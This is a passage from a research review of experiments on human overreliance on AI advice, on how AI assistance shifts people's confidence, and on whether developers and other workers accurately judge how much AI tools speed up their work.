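Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" responses "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They got no feedback, film details are hard to check from memory, and most participants had probably found chatbots fairly reliable elsewhere. Under the payment rule, even someone who thought the AI was right only 60% of the time should have answered every question with its help.

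Shaw and Nave's results are harder to explain as sensible trust, since people can check the puzzles with simple arithmetic. Between 42% and 47% of answers were right when people worked alone without incentives or time pressure, so many participants could have spotted the chatbot's mistakes. Their confidence should have been lower after wrong advice, unless they had rejected it. But checking takes effort, and most participants had nothing to gain from a right answer. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nave says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

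Trust that is sensible in one area can be a mistake in another. In the same conversation, Shaw describes people who see an AI write good code and then rely on it for subjects where it is less accurate. This mistake may last a long time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who learn the truth about the AI only when they verify its work, and otherwise get a noisy signal that is too optimistic.

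### Does trust respond to evidence?

People should trust an AI less once they learn that it is often wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in four experiments. In the first two, undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer. Depending on the experimental condition, it argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, which the participant had felt unsure about, it always argued against their original answer.

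In Experiment 1, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. An AI that had been right four times persuaded 95% of people on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In Experiment 2, without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Confidence also moved towards the AI's answer by about the same amount, 46 points when the AI had always been right and 45 when it had always been wrong.

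Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and used a harder test, in which the AI argued against the right answer that each person was surest of. With feedback, the AI with a perfect record talked 67% of people out of it, compared with 21% for the AI that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance. (A bare hint from the AI was much less persuasive than a conversation, so the way it presents an answer also matters.)

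These results partly support the rational reply, since people did respond when they had evidence. Even the 61% isn't necessarily foolish. Someone who has seen chatbots get nine answers out of ten right, and then sees four wrong ones in a row, has seen nine right out of 14. She might reasonably still think the chatbot is right 64% of the time, which is a good reason to follow it on a question she is unsure about.

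Participants didn't learn how accurate the AI was without feedback, but the study's design also made that learning difficult. Jones and colleagues chose four earlier questions that each person had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The AI's answers therefore matched the person's on two of the four whether it was always right or always wrong, so people couldn't judge its accuracy by counting disagreements.

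People showed some ability to tell when the AI was wrong. In the first two experiments combined, the AI persuaded 84% on the first question, which most people felt sure about, when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. After Experiment 2, people also rated the AI that had always been wrong as making more errors than the one that had always been right. But on the final question, they had trusted both equally. That looks more like a failure to use clues than like sensible trust, although a chatbot that is trying to persuade people may hide the clues better than an ordinary one.

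### Telling sensible trust from a failure to monitor

Researchers need to know what people would have answered before they saw the AI's advice. Jones and colleagues recorded this, but the other two teams didn't. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use such data. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses which to follow whenever the person and the AI disagree. It then splits people's shortfall into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions.

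In a hypothetical example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 54 of the 60 ordinary questions. On the other 40, its answers have a visible warning sign, and it is right on only 16.

| | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on the 60 ordinary questions | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 70 | 8 | 0 |
| Follows the AI on 60 questions at random | 54 | 0 | 24 |

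Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the largest possible gain from combining the two sources, which is 8 here. The person who always follows the AI does much better than the one who follows it at random, so rejecting an AI's advice more often isn't in itself an improvement.

But the calculation can't show why someone always follows the AI. She may have missed the warning signs, or she may have seen them and still thought the AI was more likely to be right. Item confidence would help separate these two cases, because a person who saw the signs should be less sure on those 40 questions even if she followed the AI.

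A better experiment would use an AI that is right at a realistic rate, such as 90%, and ask people how often they think it is right. It would include some mistakes that participants can detect and some that they can't, based on what they or similar people can solve alone. People who trust the AI sensibly would be as confident in the undetectable mistakes as in the right answers, but less confident in the detectable ones. If participants were equally confident in all three, even when the penalty for a mistake made checking worthwhile, that would be strong evidence that they weren't monitoring the answers. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer might make them more critical, so another group should see it straight away.

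## Why does AI help change how confident people are?

The best-supported explanation is that people judge their work with AI largely by how good they think the AI is. There is also good evidence that the wording and length of an AI's explanations affect people's confidence. There is weaker evidence that people adopt the AI's stated confidence or mistake an easy answer for a right one.

These mechanisms don't necessarily make people overconfident. In the law-school experiments, ChatGPT raised people's self-estimates about as much as it raised their scores. Confidence can also rise less than performance does.

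### Beliefs about the AI

After the test in Study 1, participants estimated that ChatGPT would have got 17.74 of the 20 questions right by itself and that they would have got 11.61 right without it. They estimated their joint score at 16.50, much closer to their estimate for ChatGPT than to the one for themselves.

A rough calculation from these averages, which Fernandes and colleagues don't make, shows how much of the overestimation could come from overrating the chatbot. Suppose the self-estimate is a weighted average of the two beliefs:

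$$\text{self-estimate} = w \times \text{belief about the AI} + (1-w) \times \text{belief about oneself}$$

The weight that fits is

$$w=\frac{16.50-11.61}{17.74-11.61}\approx 0.80$$

as if people assumed that they had followed ChatGPT on 80% of the questions and relied on themselves for the rest. With the same weight and the true averages, 13.65 for ChatGPT and 9.45 for people without help, the joint score would be 12.8. Participants actually scored 12.98.

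| Source of the error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Overrating ChatGPT by 4.09 (× 0.80) | +3.3 |
| Overrating themselves by 2.16 (× 0.20) | +0.4 |
| Scoring slightly better than the weighted average | −0.2 |
| Total overestimation | 3.5 |

On this breakdown, more than nine tenths of the overestimation comes from the error about ChatGPT.

The 17.74 average is unreliable, because the answers vary so much that some must have been above 20, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. If the valid answers averaged only 16.5, the weight on the chatbot would rise to 1, and overrating the chatbot would still account for about four fifths of the overestimation. Among the 81 people in the two score groups whose answers had a plausible spread, self-estimates averaged only 0.3 of a question below beliefs about ChatGPT.

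The error about ChatGPT is large enough to explain the overestimation, but that doesn't prove it was the cause. People who thought the test had gone well might have concluded that the chatbot must be good. However, most of the optimism was there before the first question, when participants expected ChatGPT to get about 16.5 right by itself and themselves to get 16.0 right with it. (The 16.5 average includes some impossible answers.) Fernandes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people overestimated the benefits of a sham AI system. The system gave no real help, so belief alone must have been responsible.

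Seeing the AI as a partner may also make people more confident. The 31 participants who described ChatGPT as a partner guessed, on average, that they had got 18.2 right, while the 145 who said they had relied on it heavily guessed 16.8. Both groups scored about 13. Perhaps the first group thought that they and ChatGPT would do better together than either would alone.

In Study 2, people without AI overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, even though they had no chatbot to overrate. With AI, overrating the chatbot seems to have replaced overrating oneself as the main source of error, which would explain why the total overestimate barely changed.

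### How sure the AI seems

Chatbots rarely state how confident they are, so people have to guess. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, studied these guesses in seven experiments. In most, participants watched what they were told was a person or an artificial agent do a task, and rated how confident it seemed in each choice, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the task was to find a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. Participants believed they were watching a person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way for both.

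| Task | Confidence seen in the AI | Confidence seen in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern, human-like behaviour | 54 | 46 |
| Faint pattern, machine-like behaviour | 64 | 52 |
| Faint pattern, AI described as an algorithm | 57 | 48 |
| Which country has more people | 63 | 59 |
| Which emotion a face shows | 70 | 70 |

People judged the AI to be more confident on every task except recognising emotions, perhaps because they don't expect machines to be good at that. In the first experiment, the gap shrank as participants watched more choices.

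To test whether beliefs about ability cause the difference, Colombatto and Fleming showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Participants then rated how confident each algorithm seemed on new choices, where both were right 65% of the time. They gave the algorithm that had done better before an average rating of 59, compared with 55 for the other. So beliefs about accuracy do affect how confident an AI seems, but a 25-point difference in earlier accuracy changed the ratings by only four points.

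These results don't show that people see more confidence in an AI than its accuracy warrants, because they compare the AI with a person who behaves identically, and positions on the slider aren't probabilities. Participants also rated the AI's confidence, not their own. In the experiment most relevant to users' own judgement, 52 people found the pattern themselves and then saw advice. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their answers more often if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from a person.

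### Long and confident explanations

An explanation can also make an answer seem more likely to be right than the model's own probabilities indicate. Researchers can check this by comparing the probability a language model assigns to its answer with the impression its explanation gives. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, on multiple-choice exam questions. It also tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, on trivia.

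In the first experiment 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the table, a lower calibration error is better, and so is a higher AUC. (The last row in each group comes from a second experiment.)

| Whose confidence | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| People reading its usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
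| People reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2's own | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| People reading its usual explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| People reading its usual explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| People reading matched wording | 0.11 | 0.69 |

The models' internal confidence distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, but people who read the explanations picked up little of that information. With GPT-4o, people's calibration was almost as good as the model's, but they were still poor at identifying its mistakes.

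In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of their answers, and varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and one of those phrases. People were more confident after surer wording, as they should be if they take the words at face value. They were also more confident after longer explanations, though the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

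The improvement from matched wording comes from a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a model that adjusted its wording to its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results, which makes the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65. Both are still better than with the usual explanations, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

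Participants rated the AI's answers rather than their own. The two judgements probably overlap a lot, because people who went on to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves gave the model's answer 82% of the time.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem for the claim that explanations made people overconfident. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 85% of a large set of trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who knew its usual accuracy and was 85% confident in every answer would have been 22 points overconfident without being misled by any explanation. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because PaLM 2 did about as well on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and people's calibration was worst with PaLM 2.

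Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons models write so confidently. Developers train them partly on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. A model also writes its explanation after it has committed to an answer, so the most likely next words are ones that support it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to conflict with earlier findings on the effect of explanations. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chat.

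Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than predictions alone did. Much of the increase with explanations seems to have come from people following wrong predictions. But there was no evidence that the type of explanation affected accuracy or calibration.

Marusich and colleagues, however, define calibration as how much accuracy rises with confidence. This measure might not change if explanations raised people's confidence equally in their right and wrong answers. So the result is compatible with the earlier one, and neither experiment found that longer or more persuasive explanations help people recognise mistakes. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which may have limited their confidence. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so the experiment didn't test whether a longer one raises confidence.

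Marusich and colleagues gave the same prompts to newer models and got fairly similar explanations, so they don't expect very different results, but they haven't tested the newer explanations on people. In the earlier comparison of GPT-5 with gpt-oss-20b, people who saw full reasoning overestimated their scores most. That fits a length effect, but those groups also used different models.

### Confidence that spreads

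When people make decisions together, their confidence tends to converge. *As Confidence Aligns* describes an experiment on whether people's confidence also moves towards an AI's. The AI was a conventional prediction program that gave a percentage with each answer, not a chatbot.

In the experiment, 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with the AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time alone. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the AI's, so their confidence ratings apply to their own predictions and not to the joint result.

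While people worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's (80.4%) shrank by 0.42 standard deviations. When they later worked without it, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Feedback on each answer weakened the effect, and people who received it did not end up detectably closer to the AI's confidence than they were at the start.

For most participants, moving towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were less confident than the AI but already overconfident, so any rise in confidence took them further from their actual accuracy. The researchers report that the correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.06 and then 0.03. With 270 people, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

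A more serious weakness is that every participant saw the same AI. Since most of them started out less confident than the AI, anything that made people more confident, such as practice, would also have brought them closer to the AI's 80.4%. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so, but a few would have done that through random variation alone. They acknowledge that they can't exclude other reasons for the rise in confidence. People may also have inferred from the AI's percentages, which were usually about 80%, that incomes are easier to predict than they had thought.

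Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) report that input from language models made people's decisions more accurate but doubled people's overconfidence in them. The models were also overconfident, so people may have adopted the models' confidence, but the same increase would occur if people simply overrated the models.

Working with a machine can also lower people's confidence in their own judgement. *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 14 adults judged which of two sets of moving dots was closer to vertical, rated their confidence, and then saw a partner's answer. They were less confident in their own answers when they believed their partner was a machine, although they were just as accurate and the researchers had told them that both partners were equally good. They also switched to the machine's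 answer more often. In an interview for Dolan's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (2025), Sanchez suggests that participants may have assumed the machine was better anyway.

The result comes from only 14 participants, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, thinking highly of an AI could make people too confident in the work they do with it and not confident enough in their own part of that work.

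### Answers that come easily

When people work alone, difficulty is a sign that they may be wrong. Someone who struggles with a logic question for five minutes has reason to doubt her answer. But a chatbot can give her a well-written answer in seconds, and she may take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign that the answer is right.

The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. People treat speed as a sign of confidence in others. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, each additional second before a choice lowered the confidence that participants attributed to the robot by about 11 points and to the person by about 9. This inference makes sense for people, who tend to hesitate when unsure. But a chatbot may be slow because its servers are busy, or because it is reasoning for longer, which could make its answer better.

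The law-school experiments give little support to the fluency explanation. Participants in Study 1 rated logic problems as slightly more difficult after solving 20 of them with ChatGPT (5.67) than before (5.38). In Study 2, the group with ChatGPT took about 52 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, and both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. However, the ChatGPT users had to send a message for every question and fill in an extra questionnaire, so the times don't show how hard they thought. Some participants in Study 1 may also have rated how difficult the problems would have been without help.

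The effect of length is also hard to explain with a simple version of this account. Nine words are easier to read than 115, yet people were more confident after the longer explanations. They may treat length as a sign of knowledge, and this could outweigh any effect of how easy the text is to read.

### When each mechanism leads to over- or underconfidence

Most of these mechanisms can make people either overconfident or underconfident, but comparing themselves with a better partner should only lower their confidence. The last column lists something researchers could vary to test each mechanism.

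| Mechanism | Overconfident if | Underconfident if | What to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the AI | The AI is worse than people think | The AI is better than people think | What people know about its past accuracy |
| Form of the answer | Wrong answers come with long or confident explanations | Right answers come with short or hesitant ones | Length and wording |
| Spreading confidence | The AI states more confidence than the user's accuracy justifies | It states less | The percentages it shows |
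| Comparison with a better partner | (not expected) | People judge their own contribution | Whether the partner seems to be a machine |
| Fluency | Wrong answers come easily | Right answers come slowly | The delay before an answer |

The effect of better models would therefore depend on the mechanism. If people's beliefs about AI lag behind its improvement, they will underestimate how well they did with a newly improved model. If the length of explanations matters most, people will stay too confident in the remaining mistakes if the explanations stay the same length. Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence could make people underconfident if the model is underconfident, as GPT-4o was on the trivia questions.

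People's beliefs about the AI might also explain the mixed results of the offloading experiment. They may have overestimated how much the AI helped when they handed over only the judging, and underestimated it when they handed over the remembering too.

### An experiment that would tell them apart

Researchers could prepare a fixed set of AI answers, 75% of them right, so that every participant with AI gets the same help on the same questions. They would then randomly vary four things independently:

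- whether people first see the AI's score on an easy test or on a hard one,
- whether its explanations are long or short,
- whether its stated confidence averages 60% or 90%, and
- whether its answers appear at once or after ten seconds.

A control group would answer the questions without AI, which would show how much confidence changes with practice. Everyone would rate their confidence in each answer and estimate their total score. Participants with AI would also estimate how many questions the AI got right. At the end, everyone would take a short test without AI.

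Beliefs about the AI and spreading confidence are the hardest mechanisms to separate, because showing people that an AI is 90% confident also gives them a reason to think it is accurate. The final test would help, since beliefs about the AI should matter much less once it is gone. If the AI's confidence has spread, people who saw 90% should remain more confident in their own answers than people who saw 60%. Practice can't explain that difference, since both groups would have had the same amount.

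The breakdown of the ChatGPT estimates needs a simpler test. After the 20 questions, researchers could tell half of the participants that ChatGPT gets about 14 right by itself, then ask everyone to estimate their own score. Any number can pull guesses towards it, so the other half should see the number 14 in an unrelated context. If people give their belief about ChatGPT a weight of 0.80, those who learn its true score should lower their average self-estimate from about 16.5 to between 13 and 14. If their estimates stay near 16.5, overrating the chatbot is not the main reason they overrate their work.

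## Do workers know how much AI helps them?

Workers' beliefs about how much AI helps them seem to depend more on what they expected than on what happened. In two experiments, researchers compared programmers' estimates of the benefit with measured times. Programmers in both thought AI had helped moderately, but in one experiment it had slowed them down, and in the other it had helped much more than they believed.

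### Comparing real work with imagined work

An answer key can show a person how many of her answers were right. No key can show her how much AI helped, because that depends on work she didn't do:

$$\text{time saved} = \text{time without AI} - \text{time with AI}$$

A programmer who fixes a bug in two hours with AI can time her work, but she has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI.

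A worker could do some jobs with AI and some without, but she would learn little from her own records. Suppose she times 15 jobs, picking eight at random to do with AI, and about two thirds of her jobs take between half and twice as long as a typical one. Comparing the two sets would then measure the effect of AI only to within a factor of about two. She couldn't tell whether AI was cutting her time by a third or adding a fifth to it.

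Saving time is also only one kind of benefit. AI may also let people do more valuable work in the same hours, or do the same work better. To judge each benefit, workers have to make a separate comparison with how they imagine they would have worked without AI.

### METR's 2025 trial

A randomised experiment can avoid this problem by averaging over many people and jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first direct test of programmers' beliefs about AI on real work, run for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their own project for five years on average.

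The developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times. The table converts the results into minutes for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

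| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but it had made their tasks take 19% longer.

Since they had reported their own working times, they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone who takes 119 minutes with AI and believes she saved 20% must think the job would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, but the trial's estimate is 100 minutes.

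They misjudged how much difference AI made, but they had a fair idea of which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without it.

Working with AI hardly changed the developers' estimate of how it affects their speed. The estimate moved by 4 percentage points, but it needed to move by 43 to match the measured result. This is understandable. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, too few to detect a 19% difference by comparing their own times, so they had little reason to revise their original expectation.

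Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and one developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand. Some said working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel faster, but the trial didn't test this explanation.

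The developers didn't have to use AI even when it was allowed, so any who noticed AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues therefore list over-optimism among the five likely causes of the slowdown.

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. Jobs with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, and 19% longer after Becker and colleagues adjusted for those jobs being slightly harder. But even if AI added only 2%, the bottom of the interval, the developers' estimate would still have been 22 points too favourable. Self-reported times probably don't explain the gap either. Developers who felt that AI was fast would, if anything, have under-reported their times with AI, which would have made the slowdown look smaller.

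A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what other teams might find if they repeated the trial and their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do. The estimates range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, which is a good reason not to assume that AI slowed other programmers down in early 2025. This range casts much less doubt on the gap between what the developers in the trial believed and what was measured, because they were estimating the effect on their own work.

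The developers could also have been judging AI's help by how much they got done. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, perhaps because they did more than the task required. But those who said their tasks had grown in this way were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right.

### An experiment with the opposite error

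An earlier experiment, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), found that programmers underestimated how much AI helped them. Freelancers from the hiring site Upwork had to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster than those without it, but they estimated on average that it had raised their productivity by 35%.

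These percentages may not be comparable. If "55.8% faster" means people needed 55.8% less time, they worked at about 2.3 times their normal speed, and the 35% estimate was even further below the actual gain.

Participants who had done the task without Copilot also guessed 35% on average. So those who had used it apparently based their guesses on a general impression of Copilot and not on the work they had just finished.

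*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the two experiments and attributes their different results to the tasks. AI sped up a short, self-contained exercise but slowed down work on large projects that the developers already knew well. That may explain why the measured effects ranged from 19% more time to 56% less, but it doesn't explain why both groups of AI users thought they had gained a similar amount, between 20% and 35%.

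Self-estimates in the law-school experiments also varied less than scores did. If workers' estimates are mostly general impressions, they will be too high where AI helps little and too low where it helps a lot.

### Why the test is hard to repeat

The slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025, and METR (2026) has since reported that AI probably makes open-source developers faster. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

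The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. One compared doing too much without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. More developers refused to take part, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. Another developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

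This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on 60 jobs and 50% on another 40, and all the jobs are equally long. The average saving is 23%. If her beliefs about AI lead her to keep 30 of the 40 out of the study, the average saving on the remaining jobs is only about 11%, which makes the study a biased test of those beliefs.

Newer tools also make time harder to measure. Some developers let an AI agent work on one job while they did another, and weren't sure how many hours to record for each.

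The update contains no new comparison between what developers believed and what METR measured. As of May 2026, METR's own 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had collected survey answers and field measurements from the same people on the same scale. We therefore don't know whether today's developers overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps them.

Workers may at least know which jobs AI will help with. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated from the second experiment's data that AI sped up work by 6% overall, but by 12% on jobs that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. Being able to pick out these jobs would be a form of sensitivity, even if developers misjudge the average benefit.

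Researchers can get around the refusals by comparing two AI models, so that nobody has to work without one. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Each used either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it was 1.8 times as fast.

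Researchers could test people's judgement by giving two groups different models, asking participants how far they would have got with the other model, and comparing their answers with the other group's results. This design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Surveys are much easier to run than experiments, and AI companies use them to track how much AI speeds up their own research. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

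These answers can both be right, because people with AI do different work. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If she works 40 hours and AI makes no difference to the other 36, that week's work would have taken

$$36 + 30\times 4 = 156 \text{ hours}$$

without AI, so she worked 3.9 times as fast. But without AI she wouldn't have built the website at all. If it is worth as much to her as eight hours of her usual work, the value of her week rose from 40 to 44, or 1.1 times. And on the work she would have done anyway, AI made no difference. All three answers describe the same week, so someone who says 3.9 when asked about speed isn't overconfident. The mistake is to read her answer as a measure of value.

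People also seem unsure how to answer such questions. METR meant two of its questions about value to be nearly equivalent. One asked what fraction of their work's value people could have produced without AI, and the other asked how long equally valuable work would have taken them without it. The answers differed noticeably. METR also examined seven responses because they claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could check published work in two of these cases, and it concluded that both people had overstated their gains.

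METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or made them too cautious. Another possibility is that AI is less useful for their kind of work. METR leans weakly towards thinking their estimates were more accurate, but the survey can't show whether this is right, because nobody measured how much AI actually helped any of the respondents.

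Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that their gain in value in March 2025 was about 1.3 times. Developers in METR's trial, which was running then, similarly expected AI to cut their time by 24%, equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast, and were slower with it. The survey respondents did other kinds of work, so they may have been right about themselves. But the match shows that a survey can produce a plausible and consistent figure whether or not it is true.

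There is no reason to think that one correction factor fits all workers. The developers in the trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed but were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting the newer answers by that factor would reduce the survey's threefold gain to twofold, but the Copilot users would need a correction in the other direction.

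### Small tasks

On very short tasks, people expect much larger savings from AI than they get. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people after publicly preregistering their plans. The tasks included adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarising a short text. Participants with AI used GPT-4o in a chat window.

In Study 2, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take, and 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do them with or without AI.

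| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured time saving was not clearly different from zero. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower, because they had to write or paste in a prompt first. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than the whole task was supposed to take.

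Here people estimated their unaided time well and their time with AI badly, whereas METR's developers seem to have misjudged their unaided time. The difference may come from when each group was asked. Before a task, people can misjudge either time. Afterwards, they know how long the task took with AI, so they only have to estimate how long it would have taken without it.

People also overestimated how much effort AI would save, but for the opposite reason. They correctly predicted how demanding the tasks would be with AI, but overestimated how demanding they would be without it. AI reduced the effort people reported in this study by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the 0.90 they had predicted. So using a chatbot that saves no time may still be reasonable for somebody who wants an easier task.

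Yu and colleagues also conclude that people use AI more than they realise. In Study 1, participants who could choose used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks, while a separate sample said they would want it on 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. But the separate sample was asked how they would prefer to do each task, which isn't quite a prediction, and they had no chatbot in front of them. The participants who could choose had one directly below the answer box, and some used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity. Nobody was asked afterwards how often they had used it, so the result doesn't show that people were unaware of how much they used it.

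Using AI didn't correct people's belief that it saves time. In Study 3, people who had to use AI on two tasks chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had to work alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although it was about seven seconds faster on these tasks. They hadn't seen how quickly they would have finished the same tasks alone, which may be why they learned little about the difference.

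These results apply to tasks that take less than five minutes, and nearly all of the lost time went to operating the chat window. An assistant that fixes spelling as people type would remove most of that delay, and people's predictions might then be about right.

### What workers see and what they miss

People may judge how much AI helps them by how much it produces, since that is its most visible effect. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) cites a large study of Copilot users in which perceived productivity was strongly related to how often they accepted its suggestions. Accepting a suggestion feels like progress, but the time spent correcting it comes later. In METR's trial, every developer reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes.

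Records of how much people type don't by themselves confirm that AI makes them more productive, since METR's developers wrote more code with AI but took longer. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of the developers surveyed said that AI tools had made them more productive. In logs from their code editors, the amount AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for people who didn't use AI. That gap may also reflect differences between the two groups that had nothing to do with AI.

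Some of the burden falls on other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pieces of work for review. Chen and Stratton found no clear increase in the number of finished jobs, and they could rule out an increase of more than 12%.

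Colleagues took longer to review the extra code, commented on it more and sent a larger share back for changes. Chen and Stratton didn't ask programmers how much they thought AI helped them, but a programmer who writes 30% more code could easily conclude that AI has made her 30% more productive, and never see the extra hours her reviewers spend.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, also found that results based on people's perceptions were more often positive than results based on objective measures. This is weaker evidence of overestimation than it seems, because the perceptions and the measurements mostly come from different people using different tools. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI was better. Some of the gap could therefore come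 from improvements in AI.

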